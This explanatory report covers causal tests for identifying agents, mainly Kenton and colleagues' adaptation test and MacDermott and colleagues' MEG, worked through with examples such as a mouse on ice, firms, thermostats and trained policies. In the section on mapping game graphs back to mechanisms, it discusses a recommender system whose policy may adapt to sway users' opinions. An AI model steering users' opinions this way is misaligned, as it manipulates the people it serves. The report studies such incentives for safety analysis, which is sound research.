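# Causal tests for finding agents, and what they say about agents inside agents

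## What does it mean to find an agent in a causal model?

A causal test for agency is a formal procedure for identifying which parts of a system, if any, are agents, meaning things that act in order to bring something about. The input is a causal model, which lists variables and shows which ones affect which. The output specifies which variables are choices, which are goals, and which choices and goals belong together. AI safety researchers built the main tests because an analysis of what a machine-learning system has an incentive to do can go badly wrong if it misidentifies the agent.

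The first of the two most important tests comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. The paper doesn't give the whole procedure a single name, so this report calls it the adaptation test. The second test, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), scores how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random choice does. The score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Both tests imply an agent boundary, the line between the variables that belong to an agent and those that belong to its environment or to other agents. This line is easy to draw for a mouse in a box but much harder to draw for a company, because the company's parts look like agents too.

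### A mouse on ice

In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse sits in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of sliding to the other. A piece of cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Three variables describe one run: the mouse's choice D, its final position X, and U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not.

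The causal graph of this system, D → X → U, has one node per variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. The graph doesn't show how strong each influence is. A structural causal model adds this by giving each variable a function that determines its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and its own source of noise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the functions are deterministic and all the randomness comes from the noise. So X equals D unless X's noise has the value "slip", and U is 1 when X matches the side the cheese is on, which U's noise determines.

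The model also gives the results of interventions, which are changes that somebody makes to the system from outside. Finding the mouse on the right is evidence that it chose right, but putting it there is no evidence about its choice, though doing so brings the chance of cheese to 0.9. Formally, the intervention do(X = right) replaces the function for X with the constant "right" and leaves every other function alone. A soft intervention replaces the function with a different function instead of a constant. Sprinkling sand on the ice, so that the mouse slips only one time in twenty, would be a soft intervention on X.

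So far D has been a variable like any other, with a function of its own. Treating D as a decision means leaving that function blank. What fills the blank is a policy, a rule that takes whatever the agent can observe and returns a choice, possibly at random. This mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy is just a probability of going right. Any particular policy turns the model back into an ordinary structural causal model, from which one can compute the expected utility, the average of U over all the noise:

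- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A best response is a policy with the highest expected utility available, given everything else in the model. Here, it is to go right every time. If somebody moves the cheese so that it lies on the left nine times in ten, the two figures swap and the best response becomes going left every time.

Whether the mouse itself swaps depends on timing. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before agents settle on their policies, which agents can adapt to, from interventions made afterward, which they can't. They take this distinction from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which was then forthcoming. A mouse that has lived with the new arrangement for weeks will have learned to go left, but one meeting it for the first time will go right out of habit and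 have a 30% chance of eating.

With two agents, the best response of each depends on the other. Suppose an owner decides where the cheese goes and wants the mouse to have it. If the owner always puts the cheese on the right, the mouse does best by going right, and if the mouse always goes right, the owner does best by putting the cheese there. Neither gains by changing alone, so this pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. Both always choosing left is another equilibrium. In a third, worse equilibrium, both choose by tossing coins, and the mouse gets the cheese half the time instead of three-quarters of the time.

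Now suppose the owner wants to keep the cheese. The arrows and the ice stay the same, but both reliable equilibria vanish and only the coin-tossing remains. So the prediction depends on what the owner wants, which the arrows in the graph don't show.

### Labels supplied by hand

The traditional solution is for the modeller to add the agent's goals to the model. Influence diagrams do this by drawing decisions as rectangles, chance variables as ovals and utilities as diamonds. They began as a tool for a single decision-maker. Koller and Milch extended them to several in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, published as a conference paper in 2001 and a journal article in 2003. Their definition starts with a set of agents, then gives each agent its own decision and utility variables.

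In their running example, Alice can poison the tree that blocks her view of the ocean. Her neighbour Bob can call a tree doctor if the tree looks sick, and Alice then decides whether to build a patio. A modeller can use the finished diagram to work out, for example, that Alice needs to know how Bob would respond to a sick tree before she can tell whether poisoning it is worthwhile. The modeller can also work out that Bob doesn't need to know Alice's policy, because he can see the tree for himself. But the modeller can't derive from the diagram that Alice and Bob are the agents, because the diagram assumed this from the start.

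Everitt and colleagues required the arrows in such diagrams to be causal. They wanted to use the diagrams to predict what a system would do after training on some objective, whereas earlier authors had wanted to help a decision-maker choose well. In one of their examples, a recommender picks posts, the posts shift a user's opinions, and posts and opinions together determine clicks. Once the posts are labelled "decision" and the clicks "utility", an analyst can use the diagram to ask whether the recommender has an incentive to shift opinions. Hammond and colleagues then combined the two strands in causal games, which allow several agents and support interventions. The labelled drawing of a causal game is its game graph.

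In their hiring example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm that sees only the worker's education decides whether to offer a job. An automated hiring system makes the offer in the story, but the diagram labels both the offer and its payoff (3 for hiring a hard worker, minus 2 for hiring a lazy one) as the firm's, which makes the system part of the firm. This labelling is sensible for a lesson about signalling, but it also sets an agent boundary without an argument, and readers can easily miss that.

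Modellers routinely make such choices. In their practical guide, *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) have practitioners identify the stakeholders and elicit their utilities before any game theory starts. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often just assume a causal model of an agent, and that mistakes in that model carry through into the safety analysis. They designed the adaptation test to take over the labelling by producing a game graph from experimental results. With MacDermott and colleagues' method, somebody still has to nominate a candidate decision and a candidate goal, but the method then scores the nomination.

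### What would make a label right?

Replacing the modeller's judgement requires a view of what makes something an agent, and both groups take theirs from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The idea goes back to *Intentional Systems* (1971), which concerns systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. *True Believers* (1981) spells out the method, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. The predictor treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and then predicts that it will do what its beliefs suggest will get it what it wants. Anything that people can predict this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988).

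An obvious objection, which Dennett raises himself, is that this works on everything. One could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. Dennett replies that attributing this belief and desire adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to fit.

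The same problem turns up in the mathematics. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that any variable counts as playing a best response if its utility is constant, because all policies are then equally good. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the rest of the model.

Dennett also denies that agency is purely subjective. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, he argues, but how well it then predicts is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other finger movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, with the same effect on the market. That pattern is visible only in a coarser description than the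 Martians' physics, which will matter later for whether a group of agents can count as one.

From here the two tests differ. For Kenton and colleagues, agents are systems moved by reasons. A firm sets its price because of the profit it expects, and it would probably set a different price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay that size if the pipe were wider. So the firm is an agent and the rock is not, even if the rock blocks the pipe perfectly.

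MacDermott and colleagues ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that the goal predicts what the system does, which makes agency a matter of degree. Their approach relies mainly on how the system behaves in its current environment, whereas the adaptation test needs evidence of how the system would behave in a different one.

Dennett's essay gives some support to each reading. His official criterion is predictive success, but he adds that a versatile system, unlike a simple thermostat, responds to a change in its surroundings by moving into a new state that suits them. Kenton's group tests for something close to this.

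### Where one agent stops

Inside the price-setting firm, the finance department forecasts demand and earns a bonus for accuracy. The sales department reads the forecast, sets the price and earns a bonus on revenue. The owners get the profit. One game graph of this arrangement has a single agent, the firm, whose decisions are the forecast and the price and whose utility is profit. Another has two agents, finance and sales, each with one decision and its own bonus as its utility, and profit is a by-product. Both graphs have the same variables and arrows. Each department also consists of people, who care about promotion and getting home on time, and describing them requires variables that neither graph contains.

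Jørgensen and colleagues observe that talking about what a country wants or what strategy a company is pursuing can be useful for prediction even when it is only approximate. A group may seem to act as one without a leader, like an improvising jazz ensemble, or even without a common objective, like the buyers and sellers in a market. Some authors have argued that an individual mind is itself made up of agentic subsystems. If so, Jørgensen's group concludes, no level of description is the privileged place to look for the agent. Their account of when a group counts as one agent relies on causal abstraction, a formal relation that holds when a simple causal model gives the same results as a detailed one under matched interventions.

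Asking whether a test finds *the* boundary of such a system runs together three questions, which can have different answers.

When the graph includes the forecast, the price, the bonuses and the profit, the test might find one agent, find two, or fail to decide between those readings. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers a single, correct game graph under a list of assumptions about the agents and the available experiments. MEG has no comparable guarantee. MacDermott and colleagues define its score for any set of candidate decisions, so a department and the whole firm can both score well.

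Kenton and colleagues concede that whether a variable is classified as a decision, a utility or neither depends on which other variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves U out of the mouse example, the position X becomes the utility, and the mouse appears to want a particular square instead of cheese. They also draw two game graphs for one learning system, a detailed one with two agents and a coarser one with a single agent, and accept both as accurate.

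In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use a man whose garden sprinkler breaks to show that agency depends on which variables a model includes. In a model containing only the sprinkler and the grass, he has no agency left, though he can still walk around his garden. MEG is no less sensitive to the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal may concern the system's own actions. A boundary that is unique for each set of variables but moves whenever the set changes is a fact about the system under a description that someone has chosen.

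The adaptation test returns a yes or a no and requires the modeller to say which variables describe single runs and which describe the rules behind them. MEG returns a number and doesn't require that division. Applied to the same firm with the same variables, one test could favour the departments and the other the firm. If the tests agreed, that would give some support to their shared answer, because they use different evidence. If they disagreed, an analyst would have to decide whether "agent" should mean something that adapts or something whose behaviour can be predicted from a goal.

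## How does the adaptation test pick out decisions, goals and agents?

The adaptation test is about whether the mouse would choose by a different rule if the ice or the cheese worked differently. The graph D → X → U from the mouse example can't show this, so Kenton and colleagues add the rules to the graph as variables.

### Rules as variables

Every object-level variable, meaning a variable that describes what happens in one run, gets exactly one mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its object-level parents. A tilde marks the mechanism variables. The mouse's model has three:

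- X̃ is the iciness of the floor, given by the probability p that the mouse ends up on the side it chose (0.75 to begin with).
- Ũ is the cheese distribution, given by the probability q that the cheese is on the right (0.9 to begin with).
- D̃ is the mouse's policy.

A model with both object-level and mechanism variables is a mechanised structural causal model, and its graph is a mechanised causal graph. The graph keeps the usual arrows between object-level variables, which cannot form loops, and adds an arrow from each mechanism to the variable it governs. It can also have arrows between mechanisms, and these can form loops because two agents' policies can each depend on the other's.

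Arrows between mechanisms break the common assumption in causal modelling that a system's mechanisms are independent of each other. For example, one country may have more mountains than another, but air temperature falls with altitude in the same way in both. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid for an early model with mechanism variables, in which no mechanism has any parents. Policies are an exception to this independence, because agents choose them in light of how everything else works. Hammond and colleagues had already drawn arrows into policies in games with labelled decisions and utilities, and Kenton's group used such arrows to recover the labels.

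An arrow from Ũ to D̃ summarises learning over many rounds, although it can look as if it runs backwards in time because the mouse chooses before it finds the cheese. Kenton and colleagues show this with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in round two depends on its pick and reward in round one, and that reward depends on the reward rule. If a modeller leaves the first pick and reward out of the graph, a direct arrow remains from the first round's reward rule to the second round's policy. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds then leaves one reward rule with an arrow to one policy.

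The test can't identify decisions, goals or agents in a model that lacks mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues object that the mouse therefore counts as an agent only if somebody has drawn the mechanisms, even though the models with and without them are essentially the same.

### Changing a rule and changing an event

In a mechanised model, agents can adapt to interventions on mechanisms but not to interventions on object-level variables. If somebody puts the mouse in the box every day, a mechanism intervention changes the ice or the cheese on all of those days. An object-level intervention, such as picking up the mouse and putting it on the right, changes a single day after the mouse has finished learning. To measure a mechanism, the experimenter waits until learning has finished and then watches many runs.

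With several agents, it also matters who knows about the change. If an experimenter changes the ice and only the mouse finds out, we can't conclude that the cheese's owner is indifferent to the ice just because the owner carries on as before. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) point out in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* that earlier work treated an intervention as visible either to every agent or to none. They instead let each agent respond only to the interventions it can see. They also prove that any causal intervention in a game breaks down into four basic operations: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism, adding an object-level variable and removing one.

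### The mouse's responses

If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If it goes left, the chance is (1 − p)q + p(1 − q). The first minus the second is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). So going right is better when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and going left is better when one is above and the other below.

| p (ice) | q (cheese) | Chance if right | Chance if left | Best policy |
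|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.14 | right |

Changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 flips the policy, so the graph needs an arrow from Ũ to D̃. Changing p from 0.75 to 0.25, which makes the mouse slip three times in four, also flips the policy, so the graph needs an arrow from X̃ to D̃ as well. But sprinkling sand on the ice, which raises p to 0.95, doesn't change the policy, because it only makes going right more reliable. An experimenter who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that the mouse's policy doesn't depend on the ice. Ruling out an arrow therefore requires trying every pair of settings, although a single pair can establish that one exists.

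### Terminal edges

The mouse's policy responds to the ice and to the cheese, but the mouse only wants the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate goals from means with structural mechanism interventions, which change a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level parents. For example, an experimenter could make the cheese independent of the mouse's position by tossing a coin each day to decide whether to feed it. Because this is a mechanism intervention, the mouse has time to learn that its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese.

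An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is a terminal edge if it passes two checks:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W's children have stopped responding to W. This means that W matters for its own sake and not only for what it leads to.
- Ṽ does not respond to W̃ when V's children have stopped responding to V. This means that V's rule responds because of what V brings about.

With the coin toss, the mouse eats half the time whatever it does, so a change in the ice gives it no reason to change its policy. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ therefore disappears, so it isn't terminal. Cutting off U's children can't remove the arrow from Ũ to D̃, because U has no children. That arrow does disappear if the experimenter cuts the mouse's choice off from its position, say by carrying the mouse to a random side whichever way it tried to go. The mouse then has no reason to care where the cheese is when it chooses. So the arrow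 from Ũ to D̃ passes both checks and is the only terminal edge in the graph.

*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, describes terminal edges using only the check on W's children. The check on V's children is also necessary, because some mechanisms respond to others without anything being chosen. For example, Everitt and colleagues proposed, as a safer design, a recommender whose utility is the number of clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that shifting those opinions should bring it no benefit. But suppose the engineers fit the click predictor to past data. If users started reacting to posts differently, the data would change, and so would the predictor. The utility's mechanism therefore responds to the users' mechanism. Predicted clicks have no children in the graph, so there are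 no effects to cut and the response persists. The arrow fails the check, and the procedure correctly does not label predicted clicks a decision.

### From experiments to a game graph

Algorithm 1 turns experimental results into a mechanised causal graph with its terminal edges marked. To find out whether W directly affects V, it fixes every other variable by intervention, sets W to different values and compares the resulting distributions of V. If they differ, the graph has an arrow from W to V. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery. Fixing the other variables separates direct effects from indirect ones. For instance, the mouse's choice affects whether it eats, but not when its position is held constant, so there is no arrow from D to U.

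The mouse's six variables make 30 ordered pairs, and the algorithm finds seven arrows among them: D → X, X → U, one from each mechanism to its own variable, and the two into the policy. The algorithm then checks that the result is a proper mechanised graph. It returns an error if a variable has two mechanisms or if an object-level variable directly affects a mechanism. Roman Leventov, responding to Kenton and colleagues, describes how the second error could arise with people, who can revise a policy after a single event. If there is no error, the algorithm goes through the arrows between mechanisms again, adds the structural interventions and marks the arrows that pass both checks.

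Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance variable. To group the decisions and utilities into agents, the algorithm keeps only the terminal edges, ignores their direction and treats each connected group as one agent. In the mouse's case, D and U form an agent and X is a chance variable. If no mechanism responds to any other, there are no terminal edges, and the algorithm returns an ordinary causal graph with no agents.

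An agent can have several decisions. Kenton and colleagues consider a system that acts twice, with a human who may override each action before it takes effect. Both policies have terminal edges from the same utility, so the algorithm assigns both decisions to one agent. The policies also respond to the rule for overriding, because ignoring it would generally be a mistake. An earlier diagram of this system, by Langlois and Everitt, put the policy among the object-level variables with an arrow from the override rule, which could suggest that the system sees each override before acting. With a separate layer for mechanisms, the graph can show that the system has adapted to being overridden without knowing beforehand whether a particular action will be.

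Grouping by terminal edges alone keeps agents separate when they respond to each other. In the example of the owner who wants to keep the cheese, let C be the side where the owner puts it, and K whether the owner still has it at the end. The owner's policy responds to the mouse's, and the mouse's responds to the owner's because the mouse benefits from going where the cheese usually is. But the mouse doesn't care about C for its own sake. If C had no effect on who got the cheese, the mouse would ignore the owner's policy, so the edge from C̃ to D̃ isn't terminal, and neither is the edge from D̃ to C̃. The only terminal edges run from Ũ to D̃ and from K̃ to C̃, which gives two agents. If the owner and the mouse both cared about the same variable U, the terminal edges would connect them and the algorithm would count them as one agent.

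### When is the answer right?

Kenton and colleagues state fairly weak conditions under which Algorithm 2 will find a decision if there is one. The model must include the decision's utility or some variable on the way to it. That variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Some available intervention must change which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond to it. Under these conditions alone, however, the algorithm may also label things as decisions that aren't. To exclude such false positives, the group makes five assumptions:

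1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, with at least one decision and one utility. A decision is connected to a utility of the same agent if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to the utility without passing through another of that agent's utilities.
2. Under any set of mechanism interventions, every agent plays a best response in every situation that it could face, including situations that never arise.
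3. If several policies are equally good in all situations, the agent always picks whichever comes first in a fixed order.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

According to Theorem 1, if the real system is a game satisfying these assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers its game graph exactly, including the arrows, the labels and the division into agents.

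The proof starts with the arrows. An arrow into a decision represents information available to the agent, which the agent may never use. Assumption 5 lets the experimenter impose a policy that depends on every available observation, so each of these arrows shows up in the experiments.

The proof that the procedure finds a genuine decision D uses a constructed experiment. Assumption 1 guarantees a chain of arrows from D to one of the agent's utilities, U. Using Assumption 5, the experimenter makes each variable on the chain copy the one before it, so that U equals 1 if D is 1 and 0 if D is 0, and makes everything else independent of D. In the mouse example, this means the mouse never slips and the cheese is always on the right. By Assumption 2, the agent sets D to 1. If the experimenter then reverses the rule for U, the agent switches to 0. This establishes an arrow from Ũ to D̃, which remains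 when U is cut off from any children it has.

The arrow must also disappear when D has no effects. All policies are then equally good, and an indifferent agent might happen to switch policies when the experimenter changes Ũ, which would look like a response. Assumption 3 rules this out by having the agent always break ties in the same fixed order. Real mice don't do this, so an experimenter would have to use statistics to separate responses from random drift.

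Assumption 4 prevents the procedure from labelling something a decision when it isn't. This part of the proof takes one step, because the assumption is almost exactly what the proof needs. Kenton and colleagues present it as a weak form of the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent. But Theorem 1 can't be used to answer someone who doubts that everything which adapts in this way is an agent, because if a non-agent passes the checks, the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

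If a variable W is not a utility, no terminal edge leaves its mechanism W̃. To show this, the experimenter fixes every mechanism except W̃ and the policy, and cuts W off from its children. Changing W̃ then affects only W, which the agent doesn't care about, so by Assumptions 2 and 3 the policy stays the same. Terminal edges therefore run only from an agent's utilities to that agent's own decisions, and by Assumption 1 each connected group is exactly one agent.

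Kenton and colleagues consider Assumption 1 troublesome because it excludes some systems that modellers care about, such as agents with a shared utility, and they call the other assumptions more benign. Assumption 2 seems less benign than they suggest, since it requires optimal behaviour even in a box where the floor always carries the mouse the wrong way. The theorem also requires the agent's utility to be among the variables, which MacDermott and colleagues count as a disadvantage of the approach.

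### From the game graph back to the mechanisms

Algorithm 3 takes an existing game graph and works out which arrows between mechanisms it implies. A modeller can then check the graph by considering whether the real system would respond as those arrows indicate.

The algorithm relies on s-reachability, a criterion that Koller and Milch devised for working out which other policies a decision-maker needs to know about. Kenton and colleagues use a version that covers every variable. To check whether a variable V matters for a decision D, one adds a parent to V that represents V's rule, then supposes that the agent knows what it observes at D and which option it takes. If learning about V's rule could still give the agent information about its utilities downstream of D, then V is s-reachable from D, and Algorithm 3 draws an arrow from Ṽ to D̃. This can be checked from the graph alone using d-separation,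 a standard criterion for determining which variables can carry information about others once some of them are known.

Both X and U are s-reachable in the mouse's graph. Even if the mouse knows that it is going right, learning how slippery the floor is or where the cheese tends to be would change its estimate of its chances. Suppose instead that the location of the cheese is a separate variable that the mouse can see before moving. The mouse no longer needs to know how often the cheese is on the right, because it knows where the cheese is today. So the location isn't s-reachable, and its mechanism has no arrow to the policy. Similarly, Koller and Milch's Bob can ignore Alice's policy because he can see whether the tree is sick.

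The mouse that can see also shows why Assumption 2 covers situations that never arise. If the cheese is always on the right, a policy of going right even when the cheese is visibly on the left is still an ordinary best response, because the cheese is never on the left. Once the cheese sometimes appears there, that policy is no longer a best response. The set of ordinary best responses therefore depends on how often the cheese is on each side. Hammond and colleagues show that under ordinary best response, the graph needs additional arrows to a policy from any mechanism that influences what the agent observes. Requiring a best response in every situation, which game theorists call subgame perfection, removes the need for those arrows.

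After drawing the arrows, Algorithm 3 marks the terminal edges. These come from each utility that a decision can affect along a path that doesn't pass through another of the same agent's utilities.

By Theorem 2, translating a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original game graph under the five assumptions. By Theorem 3, translating a mechanised graph into a game graph and back also returns the original if the mechanised graph comes from a game that satisfies the assumptions and every mechanism that responds to another mechanism also has an incoming terminal edge. So only policies may respond to other mechanisms. The recommender with the fitted click predictor violates the terminal-edge condition. Its game graph can't represent the arrow from the users' reactions to the predictor, so Algorithm 2 discards the arrow and Algorithm 3 can't restore it.

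Losing that arrow can make a safety analysis wrong. Everitt and colleagues had concluded from the game graph that their recommender has no incentive to control how users' opinions change. But the mechanised graph has a path from the users' reactions through the click predictor to the recommender's policy. If users became easier to sway, the recommendations would adapt, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence on the users. Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a way of obtaining the predictor that doesn't create this path, but the game graph is the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts should trust incentive analysis based on a game graph only if no mechanism other than a policy has incoming arrows.

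### What the experiments would cost

In the comments on a forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton estimated that the time needed for causal discovery grows with the square of the number of variables, but said this wasn't a carefully considered figure. The square is roughly the number of pairs of variables to check. The work for each pair can grow much faster, because showing that there is no arrow between two variables requires trying every combination of settings for the others.

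Testing even the mouse's box is laborious. To confirm that the ice doesn't respond to the mouse's policy, an experimenter who considers only deterministic rules has to compare two policies under each of four possible rules for the cheese and eight combinations of values for D, X and U. That makes 64 arrangements to test just to confirm that one arrow is missing. Each additional two-valued variable, together with its mechanism, at least quadruples that number. Measuring a mechanism also takes many runs after learning has finished, and Kenton and colleagues note that perfect precision would take infinitely many.

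Faster discovery algorithms exist, though they usually require further assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging variables to reduce their number, and expected the merged model to still show whether a system contains any agents, but not how many. According to the paper, automation is most promising where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

Everitt, one of the paper's authors, argued in the same discussion that practical algorithms were almost irrelevant to the value of the work. When a commenter replied that the paper repeatedly mentions experiments, empirical data and real systems, Everitt conceded having put the point too strongly. Everitt thinks it matters that experiments could detect agents in principle. But an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment is "not possible, at least not yet", according to the discussion under Kenton and colleagues' post.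 The test is useful because researchers who disagree about a diagram can work out what an experiment would show. The paper does this for the recommender and its other examples, reasoning from a description of each system to the arrows that Algorithm 1 would find.

### The rock in the pipe

To apply the full procedure to the rock that happens to block a pipe, let R be the size of the rock and F the flow of water. The width of the pipe is then part of F's mechanism. The rock's size doesn't respond to the width, so there is no arrow from F̃ to R̃ and no terminal edge. Algorithm 2 therefore labels both variables as chance.

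Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise an earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues (2018), under which a system is an agent if knowing its objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. Because this definition depends only on what the system actually does, the rock may qualify as an agent. The definition also works poorly for very simple agents. The mouse only chooses between left and right, and no objective could shorten the description of that choice. The adaptation test can still identify it as an agent, because the mouse's choice can change when the cheese moves.

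The test gives a different result for a rock that a plumber selected to block the pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have selected a bigger rock, and if the rock's size had made no difference to the flow, the plumber would have had no reason to consider the width. If the model's mechanisms include the plumber's selection, the arrow from F̃ to R̃ passes both checks and the rock's size counts as a decision. The two rocks could be physically identical, so the result depends on whether the experimenter lets the selection happen again after changing the pipe. The same is true of a thermostat or a trained policy that has stopped learning.

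## Is a trained system an agent by itself, or only together with its training?

A thermostat turns the heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was too cold, and would leave it running as the room got colder. The thermostat's rule doesn't change when the heater's effect changes, so the thermostat isn't an agent under the adaptation test. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent when they consider it together with the process that created it.

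Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more of them. Engineers usually freeze the policy before using it, and in most cases only retraining in a different environment would then change it. So the training process is an agent, but the frozen policy generally is not. MEG can still give the frozen policy a high score, because it scores behaviour in the current environment. Kenton and colleagues accept that considering a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they think it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

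### Where training enters the graph

Merging the two rounds' mechanisms is the step that brings the training inside the agent, as the bandit algorithm from the previous section shows. Observing the merged policy means observing the policy in round two, but intervening on it means setting the policy in both rounds. Suppose the same convention holds for the reward rule, and option A pays out 80% of the time and option B 30%. If an experimenter swaps the payouts, the swap also applies in round one, while the algorithm is still learning, and over enough rounds the algorithm learns to choose B. The graph therefore has an arrow from the reward rule to the policy, and the procedure finds an agent.

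Suppose the engineers freeze the policy once it has learned to choose A, and the experimenter swaps the payouts only afterwards. The policy keeps choosing A, which now pays out 30% of the time. The later reward rule has no arrow to the policy, so the procedure finds no agent. The algorithm and the payouts are the same in both experiments, but the results differ because merging the rounds makes every change to the reward rule also apply during training.

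A creator who is left out of the graph still influences the result. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, which determines whether its readings are correct. If people measured temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint, so the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If the modeller omits the blueprint, a change of scale still leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer now counts as the decision. Its mechanism variable used to describe how manufacturers turn blueprints into thermometers, but now describes which thermometers get made. The designer still does the adapting, but somebody reading the smaller graph could easily attribute it to the thermometer.

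### How far back does the creation process go?

Kenton and colleagues' definition allows an agent to include the process that created it, but doesn't specify where that process begins. For the thermostat, it could begin with the engineers who would have rewired it, the firm that hired and trained them, the schools where they learned about circuits, or the evolution that shaped their brains.

One could include only as much history as the policy needs to respond. For the altered heater, that means including the engineers but not their schooling or evolution, which can stay as they were. But this rule doesn't always pick out one set of creators. A homeowner who knows some wiring could also fix the thermostat, so the thermostat and the homeowner pass the test as well as the thermostat and the engineers do.

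Tracing the thermostat's design further back can also change the goal that the analysis finds. Suppose the model includes the firm's profit, which depends on whether customers' rooms are warm, and the engineers care about warm rooms only because the firm does. If profit stopped depending on warmth, nobody would redesign the thermostat to suit the heater. Warmth therefore fails the first check for a terminal edge, and profit becomes the utility. An analyst whose model stops at engineers who take pride in warm rooms would identify warmth as the utility instead.

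Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, argued in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' forum post that applying the test to a physical system requires already knowing what counts as a policy and whether anything upstream of it represents the system's influence on the world. Carey asked whether a fighting ant is acting on an inner representation of wanting to protect its queen and, if so, how accurate its belief about the coming battle must be. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it.

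Everitt replied that the paper should have given the bandit example more prominence, because it shows how a repeated game divides naturally into object-level and mechanism variables. Everitt said the ant would behave differently if ants had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. Everitt also suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. The ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, but a human would, because humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt described these thoughts as half-developed.

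The reply answers part of Carey's question. An experimenter could change the conditions so that fighting no longer protects the queen, then see whether the same ants stop fighting or only their distant descendants do. If only the descendants stop, the adaptation belongs to evolution. But it's doubtful that evolution satisfies the assumptions behind Kenton and colleagues' theorem, since it would have to produce a best response even to situations no ant ever meets. The experiment also doesn't solve Carey's first problem, because someone still has to choose fighting as the policy to watch.

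In their post on agency, MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and propose measuring its speed with interventions at different timescales. A person who feels cold can fetch a coat straight away, whereas a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. The researchers borrow a ladder from Dennett, on which Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. Specifying a timescale also limits which creators can respond, so the ant fails the test over an afternoon but may pass it over a million years. A result tied to a timescale is more informative than a yes or no, though the analyst still has to choose the timescale.

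### Systems that adapt when somebody tells them

Kenton and colleagues say that humans reliably count as agents because they would usually adapt if suitably informed, and that humans are easy to inform in ordinary language. A language model can also adapt to what it is told, even though its parameters stay fixed after training. If a user says that the heater now cools the room, the model can reverse its advice about when to switch it on. MacDermott and colleagues put language models on the Gregorian rung partly for this reason.

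In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on Kenton's definition and grade several systems by how they adapt. They list the thermostat's adaptation as "none" and the language model's as "contextual", meaning it adjusts to the conversation without changing its parameters. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a system that adapts further. A frozen language model retrieves skills from an external memory and rewrites them after feedback, which changes the policy of the whole system but not the model.

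Whether the language model's policy has changed depends on what one counts as the policy. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) describes the general problem that a system looks adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but looks like a fixed function if it always gives the same output for the same input. In a mechanised graph, one makes this choice by deciding where to put the user's message.

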